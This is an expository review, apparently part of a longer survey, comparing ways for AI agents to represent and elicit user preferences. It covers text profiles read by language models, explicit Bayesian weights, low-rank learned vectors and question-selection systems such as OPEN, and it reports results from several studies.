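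The email results show a problem with keeping people's statements as text. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information about them. The difference may be noise, but some people also described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted "user@domain.edu". In a model with explicit weights, accepting that address would count as evidence against the rule and reduce its influence, whereas a transcript keeps both the rule and the exception, and the language model has to reconcile them each time it reads them.

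### A conversation as the preference function

Blair and colleagues built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which uses a language model's interpretation of a conversation as the preference function. A person watches a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and comments on each. She then replies to GPT-3.5's suggestions about which features she seems to be using and which others she might consider. Next, the system searches further examples for the one that is hardest for it to classify, and she answers a question about it. To judge new behaviour, the system gives GPT-3.5 the whole conversation and compares the probabilities of two labels, such as "respectful" and "disrespectful". The behaviour scores 1 if "respectful" is more probable and 0 otherwise.

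The researchers tested the system on the apple-picking task and, with nine other people, on dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to put at risk. They compared it with a version that collected comments but made no suggestions, and with small neural networks that learned from up to 30 labelled examples per person.

| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
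|---|---|---|
| Conversation with suggestions | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without suggestions | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures are the accuracy in predicting each person's judgements. For respectful behaviour, they are balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, so guessing would score 50%.

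The suggestions helped in both studies. In the car study, however, a network with no built-in knowledge of ethics beat the language model by 14 points after 30 judgements. That network received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing the scenario, so someone had already chosen the features. In the apple-picking study, the network received an encoding of the agent's movements and had to learn what might make them respectful. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Text loses much of its advantage when a good list of features already exists.

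The conversations used only four examples per person in one study and six in the other, but they took 16 minutes on average in the apple-picking study and 18 in the car study. At the speed participants later labelled examples, 30 labels would have taken them about 8 minutes in the apple-picking study and 7 in the car study. For the car dilemmas, labelling would therefore have produced better predictions in less than half the time.

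An earlier account of the work, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), reports that the researchers did not train any agents on these preference functions. This matters because even a highly accurate reward function led the robot arm to fold up and spin, and a function that is wrong about a third of the time gives an agent many more errors to exploit. The language model must also reread the whole conversation for each score, which Blair and colleagues consider too much computation for large-scale training. They suggest having the model write the preference function as a program, which would take less computation to run but be less flexible.

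### Two kinds of doubt in one number

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.5 that the traveller would choose JetBlue over Delta. This could mean that the agent knows her tastes well and the two flights suit her equally, or that she either loves JetBlue or avoids it and the agent doesn't know which. Asking her is only worthwhile if the agent doesn't know her tastes.

A posterior over weights distinguishes these situations. If the flights suit her equally, most of the probability falls on weights that score them similarly. If the agent doesn't know her preferences, the probability is divided between weights that strongly favour JetBlue and weights that strongly favour Delta. The language model's single number doesn't distinguish the two situations, so when the system of Blair and colleagues asks about the example with the closest label probabilities, the person herself may be undecided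 about it.

The number may also be wrong. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so eight heads in ten flips gives 0.75. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A booking agent that made the larger models' mistake would treat a few JetBlue bookings as near proof that the traveller wants only JetBlue.

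### Changing the layout changes the answer

How a designer presents a record or asks a question can change what a model infers from the record. When Li and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no in pilot tests, the model sometimes gave the same answer to every question, so they asked for probabilities instead. Samanta and colleagues rotated the order of the answer options because models tend to favour certain positions. They also found that some smaller models gave noticeably different estimates when they received the same coin flips one at a time instead of all at once. The difference shrank in larger models.

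When preferences are stored as weights, the parser can still misread a sentence, but it interprets each sentence only once. After that, the same weights and flights always give the same scores. An agent that reads a text profile interprets it again for every booking, alongside different fares and airlines each time. It might pay $180 extra for JetBlue on Monday and refuse to pay $120 extra on Thursday, and nothing in the profile would show that these decisions conflict.

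One remedy is to add numbers to the text. *PREF* (2025), a method for judging how well an answer suits a particular user, turns the user's profile into a guideline with explicit weights, which substantially improved its judgements. Simply reminding a model of the user's preferences also helped, but not enough.

### Language models against an explicit model

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models learn from repeated choices, using a simplified version of FlightPref. Each simulated traveller has one of five possible weights on each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. This gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one who doesn't care about any feature. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller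 wanted. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights.

They compared the language models with an explicit model, the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with all 624 travellers equally likely and, after each choice, rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. It then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average of the remaining travellers' weights. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

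| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

After five choices, the best language model did only as well as the Bayesian Assistant did after one. Most of the others barely improved as they saw more choices. Gemma stayed at 37% when given 30 rounds instead of five, and asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

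The test is harder for language models than real bookings would be, because travellers who like long, expensive flights are as common in it as those who like short, cheap ones, so common sense about travellers doesn't help. Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 points for each unit of distance between a traveller's weights and Gemma's initial estimate of people's weights. The Bayesian Assistant, which started with all weights equally likely, showed no such drop.

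When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated travellers with 500 people, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because people's preferences, such as for cheaper flights, were easy to guess. But the models still didn't improve as they saw more of a person's choices. Their assumptions fill in most of what an ordinary traveller hasn't said, but they learned too little from choices to correct those assumptions for a traveller with unusual tastes.

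### Teaching a model to imitate the explicit one

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small language models on 6,240 conversations between simulated travellers and the Bayesian Assistant. The models learned to reproduce the assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. Training raised Gemma's accuracy after five choices from 37% to 76%, Llama 3 8B's from 38% to 75% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 37% to 68%.

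Training on the flights the travellers really wanted worked less well, at 61%, 62% and 53%. This is surprising, because the Bayesian Assistant is often wrong in early rounds. But its guesses are reasonable given what it has seen so far, while the correct answers depend on weights nobody could know yet. To test whether mistakes of any kind would help, Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma on correct answers with random errors 40% of the time, and it reached only 45%.

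The training carried over to tasks it had not included. On hotels, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%. On a shopping task with real products, it rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 84% for a model trained directly on shopping. A Bayesian model would be difficult to build for the shopping task, because shoppers want things like "easy assemble" or "machine washable" and no short list of features covers them all. The training therefore gives a language model some of the benefit of explicit weights on tasks where the weights are hard to specify.

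With the 500 people, the trained models even outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues see this as a strength of language models, which cope better with inconsistent choices. But the Bayesian Assistant had an avoidable weakness. It permanently ruled out any set of weights that would have led to a different choice, so one careless choice could eliminate the person's true weights. The Bradley–Terry model would only have made those weights less probable. The result therefore supports allowing for human error more strongly than it counts against explicit weights.

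*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examines what this training changed inside the models. The researchers trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to estimate the Bayesian Assistant's posterior from Gemma's internal activity. After training, the estimates became fairly accurate in the middle layers, and they were better for the model that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant than for the one that had learned from correct answers. The second model also held more information about the traveller than it used in its recommendations. Transferring the first model's internal beliefs into it improved its choices, but not to the first model's level.

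When the imitator disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, so even its mistakes were mostly sensible. The trained model thus has something like a posterior, but the traveller can see only the conversation. She can't read or correct the posterior, because it consists of patterns of activity inside the network.

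### When the model doesn't follow the profile

Qiu and colleagues also asked the language models to rate the traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5 after each round. They then used the Bayesian Assistant's formula to turn those ratings into recommendations. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for the untrained Gemma, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which shows that these models had learned more about the traveller than their own recommendations reflected.

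Their recommendations matched the ones computed from their ratings only 46%, 44% and 53% of the time, so a traveller who read the ratings would have had a poor idea of what the agent was about to book. People who played the assistant were no more consistent, at 42%.

The researchers then gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, so that it only had to choose a flight to match. Its recommendations were right 38% of the time, almost the same as before. But when they asked Gemma about the traveller's preferences and applied the formula to its answers, the resulting choices were right 62% of the time. Gemma could report much of the profile but didn't use it to choose flights. Qiu and colleagues concede that another way of presenting the preferences might have worked better. Gemma 2 9B is also a small model from 2024.

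Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap with film ratings. Their models had to work out which of four types of viewer had produced a series of ratings, then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match. Telling a model to assume the type it had identified sometimes helped.

These results suggest having the language model describe the preferences and a formula make the choice. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) introduces OPEN, a system that combines a language model with explicit weights and compares well with prompting alone. If an agent relies on a text profile instead, the user can only tell whether an edit has worked by testing it. A traveller who changes "will pay up to $200 more for JetBlue" to "$50" would need to check what the agent picks when JetBlue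 costs $100 more.

### The models of 2026

No published test appears to repeat this comparison with the leading models of 2026. The newest model that Qiu and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, and they leave open whether models trained to reason in words would do better. Among later studies, *BayesBench*, from July 2026, covers Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, and the October 2026 study of internal beliefs uses the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained.

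Newer tests of whether assistants remember and follow preferences can show that a model makes mistakes, but showing which mistakes were avoidable requires an explicit model with the same evidence. *PERMA* (2026) points out that tests with long histories mostly check whether a model can find and use what a user has said, not how it gradually builds a picture of her preferences. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier tests for relying on isolated preferences or overlooking implicit ones. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, reports that current models have difficulty with implicit information, changing preferences, and finding the right memory among many distracting ones. *HorizonBench* (2026) focuses on preferences that change over long periods.

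*PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from recent models. The system recommends scientific papers using an editable profile that includes weights on research topics. A language model extracts the interests and interprets feedback, while a formula ranks the papers and a fixed cap limits how much any topic's weight can change in a day. Over 50 days with 24 simulated researchers, its recommendations scored 55.3 out of 100, compared with 43.7 for a system that used a profile in ordinary language. People who rated the lists without knowing which system had produced them also preferred PaperFlow's, by 65.6 to 53.3.

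Replacing the language model hardly changed the recommendation score, which stayed between 54.8 and 56.3 with 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be because a formula does the ranking. People's ratings varied much more, from 69.4 to 94.1, but they also covered the reports that each model wrote about the papers. The comparison with the text profile doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because PaperFlow also used information about authors, institutions and reading behaviour. The simulated researchers had structured interests, which probably suited a structured profile.

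The gap may now be smaller than Qiu and colleagues found. Their task has only 624 candidates, so a current model that can write and run code could calculate the posterior with a short program. It would then be building an explicit model from a text record. But someone asking for a flight won't tell it to do this. To test whether the model does so on its own, a rerun of the flight task would need to give it tools for writing and running code, along with ordinary instructions.

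## Representing a person as a learned vector without named dimensions

A language model that reads a traveller's remarks uses general knowledge about people to infer the preferences she didn't mention. An agent could instead infer those preferences from what other customers chose, and represent her as a preference vector. If people who book small hotels with gardens also tend to avoid early flights, the agent can apply that pattern to a new customer even if nobody has noticed it.

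### Scores learned from other people's choices

The usual form is a low-rank model. It keeps the weighted sum but replaces the measured features with learned scores:

score(person, option) = coordinate₁ × learned score₁(option) + coordinate₂ × learned score₂(option) + …

An option's learned scores are the same for everyone, and only the coordinates differ between people. "Low-rank" means assuming that a few such scores are enough to describe everyone's preferences.

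Suppose a booking company's system has learned two scores for each hotel from past bookings:

| Hotel | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2 | 0 |
| Garden | 1 | 2 |
| Station | 0 | 1 |

For a traveller with coordinates (1, 1), Harbour scores 2, Garden 3 and Station 1, so she prefers Garden. For a traveller with coordinates (1, −1), Harbour still scores 2 but Garden and Station each score −1, so she prefers Harbour.

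The agent estimates a new customer's coordinates from her choices, keeping the hotels' scores fixed. In this example each coordinate can only be −1 or 1, and the four combinations start out equally likely. She picks Garden over Harbour, then Garden over Station.

| Coordinates | Picks Garden over Harbour | Picks Garden over Station | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| (1, −1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
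| (−1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

After two choices, the agent is 95% sure that her second coordinate is positive but only 57% sure about the first. It should next show her two hotels that differ only in score 1. This works even if nobody knows what either score measures.

Learning the scores is harder, because both the scores and everyone's coordinates are unknown at the start. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe PReF, a method that learns both for chatbot answers. A neural network takes a question and an answer and outputs the scores. PReF fits this network and everyone's coordinates together, so that the Bradley–Terry model gives a high probability to the choices people made. Because the unknown scores and coordinates are multiplied together, the fit is unstable, and different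 starting values can lead to very different results. PReF therefore starts from a standard factorisation of the table of who chose what, then refines it with a penalty on large coordinates.

### How many choices a new person has to make

PReF asks a new user to compare pairs of answers. It selects each pair to reduce the uncertainty about her coordinates as much as possible, and about 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random. On simulated users, the method scored 77% after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. The paper's text describes these figures as the area under the curve for predicting choices, but the table's caption calls them win rates. Training a separate model for each user required about 25 times as much data to perform equally well.

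Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Another test compared PReF with instructions that participants in the PRISM dataset had written for a chatbot. Answers based on those instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons. It is striking that five comparisons worked better than people's own instructions, but language models judged the answers in this test and had also supplied many of the preferences that PReF learned from.

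*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model, except that a person's coordinates can't be negative and must add up to 1. The table compares its published accuracy for new people with that of a single preference function for everyone.

| Data | Choices per new person | One function for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
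| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising, because its simulated users fit LoRe's assumption about people exactly. They score answers with a mixture of ten existing reward models, in shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The Reddit data come from real annotators. Fifty choices is a lot to ask of a new customer, though *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same number. The PRISM result would be the most impressive, with a gain of ten points from four choices, but the code has a problem.

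### What the personal coordinates add

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that LoRe's released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list. This put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. When they fixed the bug, accuracy on held-out choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than an existing non-personalised reward model. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected their published figures.

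Eldagla and colleagues then measured how much personal coordinates contribute. They split each person's coordinates into a part that everyone shares and a personal part, fitted both, and then set the personal part to zero. On the Community Alignment dataset, the full model was right about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed the full model's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

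Learning coordinates for new people didn't help either. The shared part alone predicted their choices with 66.6% accuracy. Adding a personal part reduced this to 65.4% when the model learned it from five choices, and to 66.1% when it used 50.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. In an artificial population whose members often wanted opposite things, personal coordinates raised accuracy from 52% to 91%. The method also recovered opposing preferences that the researchers had added to the PRISM data. The real data could still contain individual preferences that are too weak for the method to find, or that its representation of the answers doesn't capture. In Community Alignment, for example, Movva and colleagues slightly improved predictions by giving each person a weight for bulleted lists.

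Given these results, PReF's answers may have beaten GPT-4o's in the test with volunteers partly because they had qualities that most people like. The study could have separated the effect of these qualities from that of personalisation by also showing each volunteer some answers based on another person's coordinates, but it only compared personalised answers with ordinary ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) retested both methods on the very diverse simulated users. PReF was right 94.4% of the time for people in its training data but only 81.1% for new people. LoRe did worse than a model that treated everyone alike. The figures for new people are the relevant ones for an agent with a new customer, and they depend heavily on who runs the test.

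### From statements to coordinates

All these methods learn from choices. To learn from what a person says, a system needs an encoder, a network that turns text into a vector. A travel company could train one on customers' messages and bookings. If people who write "I can't stand stopovers" usually book direct flights, the encoder learns to give them coordinates that favour direct flights, without a feature for stops or a parser to find the word. It could also learn that people who type in capitals book cheaper hotels. That may improve its predictions, but a customer who types in capitals has said nothing about price and couldn't tell that the agent had inferred a preference for cheaper hotels.

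*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses the language model itself to encode the user. The model processes the user's history or a written summary of it, and its last-layer values at the end of that text become the user's vector. A small network then scores a possible answer using this vector and similar vectors for the request and the answer. The network is trained on how closely the words of each possible answer match what the user actually wrote, so nobody has to compare answers. On all nine datasets, it selected better answers than four general reward models with billions of parameters.

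The encoder also did about as well as PReF and LoRe, which learn separate coordinates for each user. But giving those models another user's coordinates barely changed which answers they selected, so matching their performance is weak evidence that the encoder has learned how users differ.

An encoder can also take choices as its input. Lee and colleagues propose one that turns each choice into a bell curve over possible coordinates and multiplies the curves together, so uncertain evidence counts for less. The system gets a new person's coordinates, with a measure of their uncertainty, without fitting anything. *P-GenRM* (2026) encodes records of users' preferences and groups similar ones, which gives the system information to use when a new user has left little feedback. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), the vector adjusts parts of the language model, so it changes how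 the model writes instead of scoring finished answers.

### Follow-up messages as signals

People often show what they want by reacting to an answer. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses these reactions to decide which stored preferences matter. A small language model extracts preferences from the conversation and saves them as short text notes, such as "When doing code generation, use Python". Each user also has a long-term vector and a short-term one that resets after each session. The system scores each note by its relevance to the user's request, plus a bonus for how well it matches the user's vectors, and adds the highest-scoring notes to the prompt.

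The user's next message changes the vectors. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as dissatisfaction, and "thanks" or "continue" as satisfaction. The vectors usually move towards the notes the system had just used after a satisfied message, and away from them after a dissatisfied one. A complaint may have nothing to do with the notes, since "incorrect" could refer to an arithmetic mistake. The system therefore gives a strong complaint a weight of 0.2 if it had found a relevant note, and 0.9 if it had found nothing similar to the request.

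Hao and colleagues tested this on mathematics and coding tasks with 60 simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions.

| System | Tasks completed | Sessions that ran out of turns | User's words per session (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes chosen with user vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% | 193.6 |
| Text summaries of earlier sessions | 54.4% | 28.8% | 207.5 |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 232.9 |
| Notes chosen without vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188.4 |

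Compared with text summaries, the vectors saved users some effort and significantly reduced the number of sessions that ran out of turns, but the difference in completed tasks was not significant. Notes without vectors did worse than no memory on both completed tasks and unfinished sessions. Much of the vectors' benefit therefore came from fixing a problem that the notes had caused.

The vectors hardly reflected the users' preferences. Users with more preferences in common had only slightly more similar long-term vectors, and the rank correlation of 0.04 was not significant. However, the most similar quarter of pairs did differ significantly from the least similar quarter. The long-term vectors had an average length of 0.0033 after 60 sessions, so unless the system magnifies them, they can change the order only of notes with almost equal scores.

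*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) builds a person's vector from their follow-up requests. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about mortgages and then writes "show the derivation". UPSHIFT records the language model's internal activity during its original answer and during its revised one, and subtracts the first from the second. It repeats this for the person's other conversations and averages the differences.

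The average is meant to keep what the requests have in common and cancel what is specific to each topic. Suppose three conversations shift the model's activity by (0.9, 0.6), (1.1, −0.7) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0), which keeps only the change that recurs. When the person asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of this vector to the model's activity, which moves the answer toward what she usually asks for.

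The test used 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. A language model that had read the profile played each user in 60 conversations, and another that had read it compared answers on ten new topics. With the best settings, UPSHIFT had an Elo rating of 1605 on the smaller of the two models it was tested on, compared with 1364 for ordinary answers. Elo, the chess rating system, uses the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, and a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of comparisons. The gain on the larger model was similar.

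Reversing the vector made the answers much worse, so its direction matters, but whose vector it is matters less. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also tried other people's vectors, and the user's own vector led by 32 to 72 points on the smaller model and by 37 to 105 on the larger one. A lead of 72 points means winning about 60% of comparisons. Much of UPSHIFT's gain may therefore come from changes that most of these users wanted, just as the shared part accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Community Alignment. The LinkedIn profiles describe people's careers rather than how they like their answers, so the language models that played the users and judged the answers had to guess those preferences.

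Both systems learn from follow-up messages. In Hao and colleagues' system, only the user's satisfaction affects the vectors, so a thumbs-down button could replace the messages that change them, although wording still matters for the text notes. UPSHIFT needs the wording to learn its vector, because "show the derivation" and "make it shorter" lead to different revisions and so to different vectors. UPSHIFT also needs no data from other people. But its vector changes how a model writes and doesn't score options, so it can't be used to choose a flight. The vector works only with the model that produced it, and a single vector can't represent someone who wants derivations for mathematics but not for recipes.

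### People the shared scores don't fit

A low-rank model needs no feature list, which is an advantage when a good list is hard to write. It would help the traveller who asked for "the quiet hotel". If many past customers chose hotels partly for quiet, and the listings or reviews contain some information about noise, the learned scores can reflect quietness even though nobody added a feature for it.

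But the scores can only reflect differences that mattered to enough of the people in the data. Suppose two hotels both have scores of (1, 2), but only one has step-free access. Whatever coordinates the agent gives a traveller who uses a wheelchair, the model will rate the two hotels equally. Even if she chose the step-free one a hundred times, the model would still give her a 50% chance of choosing it next time. With named weights, adding a feature for step-free access would let her explain this preference in one sentence.

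Because LoRe's coordinates can't be negative, it can't represent someone who dislikes what a score rewards unless another score rewards the opposite. In the artificial population with opposing tastes, LoRe with a single score was right 50.9% of the time, while the model that Eldagla and colleagues fitted, which allows negative coordinates, was right 89.0%.

More scores would cover more kinds of people, but each adds a coordinate to estimate for every new customer. With 40 choices per person in PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit in using more than six scores. They also needed several people to judge the same pairs of answers. PRISM's participants hadn't done this, so the researchers used language models to supply extra judgements. A travel company with no customers yet would have neither a record of each person's choices nor several people's judgements of the same pairs.

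### Parameters without meanings

The vector's coordinates are explicit parameters in the mathematical sense. The agent can store them, put probabilities on them and multiply them by an option's scores, as it does with weights. But they aren't connected to anything a person might mention.

The hotel example shows why. Suppose another system replaces the two scores with their sum and their difference. Garden's scores change from (1, 2) to (3, −1). A traveller's new coordinates are half the sum and half the difference of her old ones, so (1, 1) becomes (1, 0). Garden still scores 3 for her, and every other prediction stays the same. But her new coordinates give the second score no weight, although her old ones weighted both scores equally.

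Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. both point out that the scores and a person's weights in a low-rank model can be recombined in endless ways. Every version predicts the same choices, so the agent can't learn anything about the person from a single coordinate. LoRe's restrictions rule out many of these versions, but they don't attach words to the scores that remain. In a model with named features, the designer fixes what each feature measures. The weights on price and distance may be hard to learn when the two rise together, but each weight still refers to a known feature.

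A vector without named dimensions is hard to correct. Suppose a traveller says, "I don't care which airline I fly." With named weights, the agent sets the airline weights to zero and leaves the rest alone. In a low-rank model for flights, switching the same flight from Delta to JetBlue might raise its first score by 1 and lower its second by 1. The traveller's two coordinates weight these scores, so she is indifferent between the airlines whenever the coordinates are equal. If they are now (2, 0), the agent could change them to (1, 1), (2, 2) or (0, 0). Each change does what she asked but also affects how the agent ranks flights for other reasons, and the agent can't tell from her sentence which to pick.

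To get this far, the agent already had to work out how the airline affects each score. Reading the vector takes a similar translation step. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label each direction from the answers at its two extremes ("Informal vs. Formal", for example). Without such labels, the agent can still work out which choice between two hotels would best help it estimate a traveller's first coordinate, but it can only show her the hotels and wait for her to choose.

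## Combining named weights with a language model to ask and to correct

An agent that models a traveller's preferences with named weights can ask her in words whether quiet matters more than distance, as well as showing her two hotels to choose between. It can also tell her what it has concluded from her answers and let her correct it. A language model can supply the names and write the sentences, while a formula containing the weights predicts her choices.

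Two systems divide the work this way. OPEN, a GPT-4-based system from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (March 2024), uses the weights to decide what to ask. Weights-to-words (preprint, July 2026) tells people what it has inferred from their choices and turns their edits into evidence. People answer both systems by clicking, so the experiments don't show how well an agent can learn weights from free-form remarks.

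### How OPEN builds a question

OPEN starts from a short description of the task, such as recommending news articles. GPT-4 then lists ten topics that might affect which articles someone reads, ordered by how likely they are to matter. Its instructions are to leave out topics on which anyone's preference would be obvious. In the study, the topics included politics, sport, food and science.

Each topic has a weight whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero. GPT-4's ordering of the topics sets the width of each curve, which is the base width multiplied by 1.2 − 0.12i for topic i. If i counts from 0, the first topic's curve is ten times as wide as the tenth's. (If it counted from 1, the tenth weight would start at zero and could never change.) A wide curve allows for strong likes or dislikes, so the agent can infer from the ordering which topics are likely to divide readers, but not whether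 this reader likes or dislikes a topic.

The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so OPEN represents it with a sample of possible readers, which the paper calls personas. Each persona is a set of ten weights. After every answer, OPEN gives more influence to the personas that would probably have given that answer, fits a bell curve to the result and draws new personas from that curve.

Each question compares two imaginary articles, each covering two of the ten topics. There are 45 pairs of topics, so there are 990 possible comparisons. If both articles cover politics, that topic cancels out and the question compares only the other two. OPEN calculates which comparison would be most informative, and GPT-4 puts it into words and invents a title and a one-sentence description for each article. The reader clicks on the article she prefers.

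The invented articles make the question easier to answer, but they can also mislead the agent. If GPT-4 illustrates "food and science" with a funny headline, the reader may click on it for the joke, and OPEN will attribute the click to an interest in food and science.

### Choosing the most informative question

OPEN measures a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the weights:

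EIG(question) = H(weights) − Σ P(answer) × H(weights after that answer)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For candidates with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The formula that contains H sums over the possible answers because the agent has to pick its question before it knows what the person will say.

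Suppose an agent is choosing a question for a traveller. Her weight on JetBlue is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The agent knows that she doesn't care where she sits and that her weight per stop is −1.5. It could ask her to choose between JetBlue and Delta, between a window and an aisle seat, or between a direct flight and one with two stops, with everything else equal.

The probability that she likes JetBlue rises from 0.5 to 0.88 if she picks it and falls to 0.12 if she picks Delta. Either way, the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.53, so the question gives 0.47 bits of information. The other two questions give none, because the answers would be the same under both candidates.

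A second calculation gives the same result and shows more clearly why the seat question fails. It takes the agent's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her weights.

| Question | First option, if she likes JetBlue | First option, if she dislikes it | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the weights were known | Information gain |
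|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue or Delta? | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Window or aisle? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Direct or two stops? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

An agent that asked about whatever it found hardest to predict would mistakenly rate the first two questions equally, and so would an agent that relied on a language model's single probability.

The formula also gives repeated questions less value. Once she has picked JetBlue, asking the same question again is worth only 0.21 bits, so the agent will usually do better to ask about something else.

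Expected information gain treats all knowledge of the weights as equally useful, even knowledge that will never affect a booking. To help people find a flat to rent, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, instead pick the pair whose better member has the highest expected score. For the traveller, a choice between JetBlue and Delta is worth 0.47 bits whether both flights are direct or both have two stops. But the better flight has an expected score of 1 in the first case and −2 in the second, so under their rule the agent would ask about the direct flights. That seems sensible, because people probably answer more carefully about options they might take.

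### What people did with OPEN's questions

The researchers recruited between 39 and 48 people for each version of the system. Each person answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs, shown as the headlines and opening lines of real New York Times stories. GPT-4 rated each article on the ten topics so that OPEN's formula could predict the choices. The researchers measured how far prediction accuracy rose above its level before the first answer and added this up over the session, which favours methods that learn early.

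OPEN's formula gained more accuracy from the same questions and answers than GPT-4 did by reading the conversation. OPEN's way of choosing questions also helped, as the formula's accuracy rose more after OPEN's comparisons than after comparisons that GPT-4 devised from the same ten topics.

The second result is easier to interpret than the first. OPEN's weights start out centred on zero, so its first predictions are close to random, whereas GPT-4 can start with a reasonable guess about what most people read. A method that starts lower has more room to improve, which may explain part of the formula's lead over GPT-4. This difference can't explain the advantage of OPEN's questions, because both sets of questions were used with the same formula from the same starting point.

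Another group received OPEN's comparisons as rows of ones and zeros, with a list of what each position meant. Their answers led to significantly worse predictions, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The language model was therefore necessary for putting the comparisons into words, even though OPEN learned the weights only from clicks.

People found the different kinds of question about equally demanding. But some who talked to GPT-4 without OPEN complained that it repeated itself or ignored their answers, and one said it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'". The group that answered GPT-4's own comparisons at first thought these covered their preferences well, but rated the comparisons much lower after seeing the real articles, and the predictions hadn't been any better.

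These results are for one subject and one language model, GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, and a newer one may well repeat itself less. Still, *BED-LLM* found in 2025, using 200 simulated users, that choosing a language model's questions by expected information gain led to better film recommendations than prompting alone. The advantage was clearest when the model asking the questions and the model playing the user came from different families. A test that uses one model for both roles may therefore make simple prompting look better than it would be with real people.

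### People's own rankings

At the end of the OPEN study, participants ranked the ten topics by importance. The researchers converted each ranking into weights that fell either linearly or exponentially with rank, and used them to predict the same person's choices. These weights predicted the choices less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned from clicks. The researchers conclude that people's rankings are not a good guide to their actual preferences.

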